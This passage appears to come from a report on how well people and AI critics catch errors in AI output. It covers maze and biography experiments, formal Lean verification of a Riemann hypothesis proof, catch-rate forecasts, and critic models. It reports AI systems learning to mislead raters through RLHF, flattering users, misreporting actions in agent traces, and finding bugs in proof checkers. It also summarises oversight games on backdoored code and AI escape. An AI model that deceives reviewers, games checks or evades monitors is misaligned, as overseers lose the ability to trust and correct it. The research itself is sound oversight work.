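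In the fifth study, people valued explanations most when the explanations saved them the most work. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also got an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. Each credit was worth at most a tenth of a cent.

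Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose an error costs $20 in the earlier example of invoice totals. If the AI cut the cost of a check from $4 to $1 by marking the relevant line on the invoice, the threshold for checking would rise from 77% to 92%, so many more totals would be worth checking.

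Checking was unusually easy in the experiments because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. Real AI systems can give wrong answers with no visible flaw. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the mazes, so they may have checked more willingly than someone reviewing invoices all day.

### Decisions that are hard to check

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five, including physician, surgeon and psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's suggestion, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

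The researchers selected 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and measured their difficulty by how much people disagreed about them without AI help. On the easy ones, people who saw highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder and disappeared on the hardest. Even on easy biographies, people with AI help did worse than people without it, whether or not they saw highlights.

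The evidence is modest because it comes from one task and 14 biographies. The change in how often people accepted wrong answers was statistically significant, but the change in how often they chose the right profession was not.

The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other, because their tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but anyone can check whether a proposed route avoids the walls. A biography is hard to classify when it fits several professions, whatever its length, and the highlights don't show which profession is right.

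Suppose an AI is asked for the occupation of the person in a biography, answers "surgeon", and highlights "patients" and "hospital". These highlights are useful only to a reader who mostly knows the answer already. Someone who can tell that the biography describes a psychologist will see that the words are weak evidence for "surgeon", but the words don't help someone deciding between surgeon and physician, because both treat patients in hospitals.

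A useful test of an explanation is therefore whether someone who doesn't know the answer could use it to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They could do so with a highlighted route through a maze, but not with highlighted words in an ambiguous biography.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed only from the case and the AI's answer can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both. Any benefit must come from making the information easier for real people to use. A highlighted route does this because tracing it is quicker than searching for one. The proof doesn't cover a quotation that the AI found elsewhere, since that can give the reviewer new information.

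### Four kinds of output

Someone assessing an oversight plan can sort what reviewers will see by asking the questions below in order and stopping at the first "yes".

| Question | Kind of output | Example | What the reviewer contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check it against an exact statement of what is wanted? | Checkable by machine | A mathematical proof in a formal language | Confirms that the statement is the intended one and that the check ran properly |
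| Would a trusted source or a new measurement settle it? | Checkable against outside evidence | A chatbot's claim about the maximum dose of a drug | Decides whether the source is reliable and really supports the claim |
| Can a person check some of its steps or sections separately? | Checkable in parts | A research report with code, citations and a conclusion | Checks the parts, then judges whether they support the conclusion and what is missing |
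| None of these | Checkable only by expert judgement or later outcomes | A prediction that a borrower will repay a loan | Gives an independent opinion and compares many predictions with what happened |

Sorting works best on individual claims, because one output often contains claims that need different kinds of checks. Suppose a programming agent adds a payment page to a website. A program can test whether the page adds up prices correctly, and a programmer can compare the card fees with the bank's published list. Somebody still has to judge whether customers will find the page confusing. Classifying the whole page as machine-checkable because it passes its tests would leave out that judgement.

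**Outside evidence** is useful only if it is independent of the AI. A second chatbot that repeats the claimed dose may have made the same mistake, while the manufacturer's leaflet should show whether the dose is right. The reviewer also has to look at the evidence, which most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never did. Showing quotations without the AI's verdict can make this easier, but the reviewer must still notice if a quotation leaves out an exception for children.

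**Checking in parts** can reduce the reviewer's work. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of a route through a maze might help almost as much as highlighting all of it, since the reviewer would only have to find the last stretch. Research reports are harder to check this way because every part may be correct and the conclusion still wrong. A reviewer who reruns the code and opens the citations still hasn't checked whether the researchers left out a failed experiment. Confirming many true details may even make the reviewer too confident, as seems to have happened to the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study. Dividing the parts among several people or AI systems doesn't remove the need to judge the whole report.

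**Expert judgement and later outcomes** provide the weakest checks on a single answer. Fok and Weld describe an AI that makes the same prediction for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The prediction was right in only one case, and no reviewer could have told the two apart. Outcomes are informative only over many cases, and some decisions prevent anyone from seeing them. In an example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman, nobody finds out whether a patient had the disease if the doctor decides against a biopsy.

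Many AI safety questions are of this last kind, such as whether a proposed test would reveal that a model is hiding its abilities. An expert can give a valuable opinion, but the organisation shouldn't assume they will catch most of the AI's errors. It could record the expert's view before showing them the AI's, then follow up enough cases to find out how often each was right.

An organisation can sometimes make an output easier to check by asking for it in another form. Instead of asking an AI whether a contract limits the company's liability, a lawyer could ask for the exact clause. The lawyer can read that clause in a minute if the AI finds one, but still has to read the contract if the AI reports that there isn't one.

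### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive example of machine checking is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the release had no paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

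The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, although the code had about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, and nobody could follow the mathematics at that speed.

Volunteers had to confirm four things:

1. **The formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in print more than a year earlier, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof.
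2. **The code compiled.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proved that statement and not a similar one.** The volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge's code had proved.
4. **The proof was valid.** Lean's official checker and several independent ones accepted it. They examined an exported copy that couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original.

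Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check by an outside mathematician. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contained no extra assumptions. A group at Anthropic then used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted after about five hours.

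None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with help from AI, but the November 22 draft still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses to connect its argument to the result. Mathematicians knew that the proof was right before they could fully explain why. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents.

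### What people still have to check

The checking programs can also have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's official checker. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software that runs it works properly.

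Claude wrote con-leche and that proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official checker verified the proof. This is slightly circular, since Claude also helped find the Riemann proof. But for a false proof to get through, every other checker would have to miss the error too, and third parties had written several of them in other programming languages. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

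A more ordinary danger is that the formal statement isn't the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean also lets *a*, *b* and *c* be zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

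A mistake that makes a formal statement false would come to light eventually, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof can be valid yet establish less than people wanted. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its recent mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

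Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement based on definitions that experts had already examined, but an AI-generated proof of another famous result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most important groups. Reviewers could get tired or miss a subtle error in those definitions, as they could in any other AI output.

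### Why most oversight questions have no formal statement

Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as equally suitable for verifying mathematics, software, hardware and protocols. The effort of writing proofs used to be a serious obstacle. Langley describes an earlier project, seL4, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software. If AI can write most of the proofs, many more programs could be verified. An organisation might require proof that a program never writes outside a certain folder, or that an encrypted message always decrypts to the original.

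But a reviewer usually has to answer questions such as whether a command is safe to run on this server, whether an agent did what its user wanted, or whether a model is trying to deceive people. Nobody has written definitions of harm or deception that experts accept the way mathematicians accept the definition of the zeta function. Some of these questions also depend on facts outside the program. A proof that a command deletes exactly one file can't show whether that file was the only copy of a customer database.

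People can still turn part of a question into a formal rule that a computer can check. For example, they could require proof that an agent's program never deletes a file. A program could satisfy that rule and still replace every file's contents with zeros. The proof would be valid, so a person has to notice that the rule doesn't protect the data.

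## Estimating how review will hold up as AI becomes more capable

Where nobody can write a formal rule for accepting AI output, people will have to keep reviewing it. The catch rates measured in experiments so far are for particular reviewers and AI systems, and some of those systems are years out of date. An organisation that plans to rely on reviewers for several more years needs to estimate how those rates will change.

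The most direct evidence would come from having comparable reviewers check work from successive generations of AI. Most experiments instead change one thing at a time, such as how rare errors are or what the reviewer sees. Applying their results to future AI requires extrapolation, which is better justified for some changes than for others.

### The shrinking knowledge advantage

An early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), had encouraging results. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. Participants try to get correct answers from the AI without expert help, and the researchers then check the results against known correct answers. This imitates the situation of people overseeing an AI that knows more than they do.

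Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group got exam questions, many of which needed specialised knowledge. The other got questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, which wasn't enough time to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
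| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the AI did about ten percentage points better than the AI alone. Bowman and colleagues still warned that the result didn't justify using such a simple method to oversee more capable systems. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer usually can't. The averages cover only four people per task, because the researchers left out one person in each group who had beaten the AI unaided. On the exam questions, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underestimating their accuracy to slightly overestimating it.

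Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by questioning the AI closely, we might expect longer conversations to have gone better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. The results don't prove this, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations, and length made no difference on the story questions.

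A rough calculation shows that participants could have reached their score with the AI by deferring to it whenever they didn't know the answer. If they knew some answers for certain and guessed among four options on the rest, their 57.2% accuracy without the AI implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. The AI was also right 57.2% of the time when the researchers put each question to it directly. Taking its answer to everything they didn't know would have given participants 75.6%, almost exactly what they achieved. The close match is partly luck, because people misjudge what they know and the AI probably did worse on the questions they couldn't answer. Still, participants could have achieved this result without any skill at spotting AI errors.

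If this explanation is right, adding a person raises accuracy by the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the AI's error rate. The person who knows 43% of the answers adds 18 percentage points to an AI that is right 57.2% of the time, but only about two points to one that is right 95% of the time.

The catch rate would nevertheless stay at 43% if the AI's remaining errors were spread evenly over what the person knows and doesn't know, but an even spread seems unlikely. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned to distrust the assistant's arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, which are no longer dependable weak spots now that a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on the errors that clinicians and AI share, cites evidence from breast screening that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also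 difficult for AI. When Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that their participants knew little about, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

As AI becomes more capable, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of its errors, though how much smaller depends on the task. An organisation can check for this by recording whether its reviewers and the AI fail on the same cases, and repeating the comparison whenever it changes the AI.

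### Rarer errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The same thing happens to people who label images for training AI. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that as targets became more common, labellers missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. Combining several people's votes usually reduced both kinds of mistake, but not where the prevalence effect was strongest. Once the typical reviewer misses more than half of errors, adding reviewers to a majority vote makes it miss more. For example,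 if each of seven independent reviewers misses 60% of errors, a majority vote will miss 71%.

Part of the effect is a sensible adjustment rather than a lapse of attention, since reviewers have reason to demand more evidence before flagging an output when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer's impressions of how suspicious outputs are follow a bell curve, and wrong outputs seem on average two standard deviations more suspicious than right ones. The results below are for a reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and false alarms equally.

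| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones in every row. If missing an error did 99 times as much harm as a false override, the reviewer in the bottom row should return to the top row's standard, which would catch 84% of the errors and reject 16% of the correct outputs. An organisation can therefore counter some of the prevalence effect by changing what it rewards, if it can tolerate the extra rejections.

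There is less evidence on people reviewing AI output. The most suggestive result comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. People seem to have become less vigilant after a single success, although only six people contributed to the second figure. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate also fell during a session, but tiredness could explain that as easily as the rarity of dangerous commands. Neither experiment deliberately varied how common errors were.

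Replacing the person with an AI reviewer may not remove the problem. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could check an AI's draft by looking up figures in company statements. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in nearly every review it checked either everything or nothing. In one test, it corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed a mistake, so the errors it missed were ones where it hadn't looked up the relevant line.

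### Outputs trained to win approval

Training a model on human ratings rewards whatever the raters approve of, including mistakes that look right to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers, some from before this training and some from after. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems. Some of the trained model's programs were wrong but still passed the evaluators' tests.

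In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) found that people checked claims faster with a model's explanation than with a search engine, and about as accurately overall. But people tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong.

Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the size of these effects may be quite different today, but the incentive remains. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which flattering models endorsed people's actions more often than human judges did, yet users preferred and trusted those models. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude, in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. These findings concern what people like, so they support the mechanism but don't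 measure how many errors reviewers now miss.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train on the approvals of tired or inattentive overseers, the next model will learn the errors those overseers missed.

The risk of rewarding persuasive mistakes depends on how the developer evaluates outputs. If a program compares answers to a mathematics problem with the correct one, a wrong answer gets no reward, however persuasive it is. A research plan has no correct answer to compare it with, so a persuasive but mistaken plan may get a high rating. We should therefore expect the problem to be worst for outputs that only expert judgement can check, where reviewers already have the least information to judge by.

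### Longer work and confident reviewers

Many agents still work in short stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Longer runs give an agent more chances to make errors. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of introducing an error, a ten-step run contains at least one about 5% of the time, and a 200-step run about 63% of the time. As runs get longer, the share containing an error can therefore rise even if agents make fewer errors per step. The reviewer of a long run should expect a mistake and has to find it among hundreds of correct steps.

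Agents usually provide a trace, a record of what they did and why. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of how well people use traces to find mistakes made by a web-browsing agent. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent's standard trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

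The researchers then tried several ways of summarising the trace. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the requirements of the task. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process, though a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). A study this small could fail to detect a modest gain in accuracy. But an organisation that judged the interface by speed and user confidence would have considered it a clear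 success.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied where review breaks down by having each participant supervise an agent on six short Python tasks. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 39% of these defects (28 of 71).

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
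|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it this way (two more fixed by other means) | 26 |

Almost everyone did some checking, but the biggest loss came from checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero, while testing it with a cancelled charge would not.

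Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Time was a better indicator. Participants took 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though finding and repairing a fault takes longer than overlooking it. A plan that relies on reviewers to ask for help when they feel unsure would have missed most of these failures.

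The defects also varied in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of those in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. An average catch rate from one set of planted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another set. Neither team compared short runs with long ones, so the idea that catch rates fall as the work gets longer is plausible but still an extrapolation.

Reviewers of long work also have to explain what is wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues replayed real hospital admissions and had AI systems make a series of medical decisions as the evidence arrived. When a system first appeared to make an error, the researchers either did nothing, told it to reconsider, or gave it a correction with reasons.

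| Feedback after the first error | Error gone at the next decision | New, unrelated potential harm within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Simply rejecting the decision was hardly better than saying nothing. Corrections worked much better but were more often followed by new problems, partly because the AI seemed to keep applying the advice after the patient's situation had changed. An AI drafted the corrections, so the experiment shows what good feedback can do rather than how often human reviewers would provide it.

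Checking only the end result would have missed many of the problems. Among the hospital cases with an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent, which is hard to notice in a record of what the AI did.

### Skills that fade without practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Operators of a highly automated system get little practice at the task, yet they must take over when the system fails, which is when they most need the skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents create the same problem, and that some users may never learn the skills.

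*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

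The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. The study also measured unaided performance rather than the ability to catch AI errors. But a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas will presumably be worse at noticing one the AI missed.

The evidence for software is much weaker. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues complained that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. In the main experiment, participants with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. Python skill did seem to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

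If AI use turned advanced programmers into intermediate ones, their catch rate might fall by roughly a third. This is a guess based on comparing different people, and nobody in the experiment lost skill. An organisation could guard against this loss of skill by having reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI, which would also show whether their unaided performance was slipping.

### Disagreement about what counts as an error

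Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Chen and colleagues asked ten people with clinical backgrounds to judge the same 50 AI decisions, each of which an AI judge had flagged as a system's first error. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Question about the decision | Agreement (kappa) |
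|---|---|
| Does it contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Is it unacceptable? | 0.04 |

Suppose two specialists each consider 30% of an AI's decisions wrong, and their agreement is 0.28. Each will then reject only about half of the decisions the other considers wrong. If the organisation treats one specialist's opinion as the truth, the other will appear to catch only about half of the errors, however carefully they work.

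Kappa can make disagreement look worse than it is, especially when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), clinicians judged whether errors that AI models had planted in medical text were meaningful. For the most clear-cut kinds of error, pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 84% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.29. A similar effect may have lowered Chen and colleagues' figures, because an AI judge had already flagged all 50 of their decisions.

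The disagreement is more than a statistical artefact, however. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's opinion was treated as correct.

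Agreement also depends on what is being judged. The clinicians in *When Rubrics Fail* agreed on every planted dosage error, though there were only nine pairs of ratings. In Chen and colleagues' main study, agreement, measured on a related scale, was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but 0.28 for the clinical quality of individual decisions and 0.23 for their potential harm.

More capable AI will probably make fewer clear-cut errors, such as a wrong dose, so a larger share of its remaining errors will be debatable. If this inference is right, measured catch rates would fall partly because experts disagree about what counts as an error. Reporting clear-cut and debatable errors separately would keep an organisation from mistaking this disagreement for worse reviewing. For debatable errors, several independent opinions are more informative than one person's approval.

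### Forces that make review easier

The number of errors that reach users is the number of outputs multiplied by the AI's error rate and by the share of errors that the reviewer misses. A lower catch rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more errors reach users, because a better AI makes fewer of them.

| Outputs | AI accuracy | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
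| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 37 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 37% | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 20,000 | 99% | 10% | 20 | 180 |

With the better AI, far fewer errors get through even if the catch rate drops to 10%. The reviewer then contributes almost nothing, and even a fairly careful reviewer could make results worse on average, because the break-even false override rate falls with both the catch rate and the AI's error rate. If the organisation responds to better AI by using it 20 times as much, more errors reach users than before (last row). The calculation doesn't allow for the greater harm each error may do when people give AI more important work.

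Higher accuracy may also reduce the need for review less than expected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. The amount of review an AI needs therefore depends on more than its accuracy.

Better AI could also give reviewers better evidence. Bowman and colleagues' participants found it useful to ask the assistant to quote the part of the story that contained the answer, which they could then look up. A stronger model should find the right passage more often, though it could still leave out passages that contradict its answer.

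Developers can train models to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that were correct and convincing to a smaller checker model. They also trained the checker, using wrong solutions written to fool it. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the solutions meant to be helpful.

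The same people became less accurate at judging solutions meant to deceive, so the method made a deceptive model's mistakes harder to spot even as it made a cooperative model's work clearer. Training also required correct answers, which mathematics problems have but research plans usually lack. It remains an open question whether the method would make an agent's 200-step run easier to review.

Reviewers can improve too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspecting that the researchers had planted defects. Even so, a rise this large is a reason not to assume that today's catch rates will stay the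 same.

### A model of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn such forecasts into numbers. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a usually more capable Houdini, who tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

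1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, one rated 200 points lower wins 24%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that below some minimum level of general ability, small improvements in it don't make a player better at the game. Above that level, they assume that skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability until the player has mastered the game. If Houdini's line is steeper than the Guard's, oversight gets harder even when both players' general ability rises by the same amount.

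The researchers estimated these lines by having language models play four games against one another. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on a public chatbot leaderboard. They also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. Two links that each hold 80% of the time give a 64% chance of success. The table shows the estimated chance of success with the best number of links when the final system is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

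| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better on the main set of debate questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped Houdini more than the Guard because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to spot.

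All the players were AI systems, so the percentages don't describe human reviewers. A person doesn't automatically get better at reviewing when a new generation of AI arrives. If we therefore treat an unaided person as a Guard with a fixed rating, every 100 points that Houdini gains at the game cuts the person's odds of winning by about 44%. Someone who now stops 80% of attempts would stop about 29% after a 400-point rise. Good assistance could also raise the person's rating, but the model can't predict by how much.

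The games also leave out much of what makes real review difficult. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might behave differently. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and real attacks can be spread over many files. Links in a real chain of oversight may also fail together, for example if two models share a blind spot, so multiplying their individual probabilities could give a badly wrong estimate.

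In every game, the Guard also faces an opponent who is trying to win. A reviewer at work mostly sees correct outputs and a few mistakes that are probably accidental, and has to stay alert through all of them. The slopes are therefore more useful to an organisation than the percentages. It can find out whether its own reviewers are keeping up by giving them comparable tasks with each new model and recording how many errors they catch.

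## Choosing critics, debate or divided tasks when a reviewer cannot judge alone

If reviewers catch fewer errors with each new model, an organisation can ask them for a different judgement. For example, it could ask whether line 340 of a 2,000-line program contains the bug that another AI claims to have found there, rather than whether the whole program is correct. Researchers working on scalable oversight have mostly studied three ways of doing this.

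| Method | What happens before the person decides | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics | A second model lists flaws in the first model's output | Whether each flaw is real and serious |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers | Which side is right |
| Divided tasks | A person or a model splits the question into parts | Each part separately |

### AI critics

In the best-known experiment on critics, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to quote suspicious passages from code and explain what was wrong with each. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic to write the kind of critique that ranked highly. The contractors knew where the bugs were, so they could tell whether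 a critique had found them.

The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the critic's review to a person's 63% of the time. The researchers think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries used.

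Critics also report bugs that don't exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also contained more imaginary ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques of the same code and selecting one with a scoring formula. The formula gave a critique extra credit for each passage it criticised, and increasing that credit led to more thorough critiques with more false alarms. An organisation therefore has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each extra bug found.

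Contractors who started from the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so a bug that the critic missed probably went unreported. Every program in these tests contained a known bug, so the results can't show how often a critic would lead people to reject correct code.

When errors are rare, most of a checker's warnings can be false. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six models as checkers of an AI agent that worked in a simulated hospital records system. If 1% of the agent's runs contained a fault, only 25% of the best checker's warnings would be real. If 5% did, 63% would be. A reviewer who finds that three warnings in four are false may stop taking them seriously.

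When the checkers saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. They did far better when they could see the agent's actions and the system's responses. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from a patient's record. Critics, like people, seem to judge an AI's work better from evidence of what it did than from its own explanation.

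More recent models still miss planted flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, and 75.6% of their reviews recommended major revision or rejection. When researchers inserted one serious flaw into each article, the best model found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%. Some of the harsh reviews may have been justified, since published articles contain real mistakes, but a reviewer would learn little from a critic that objects to most articles.

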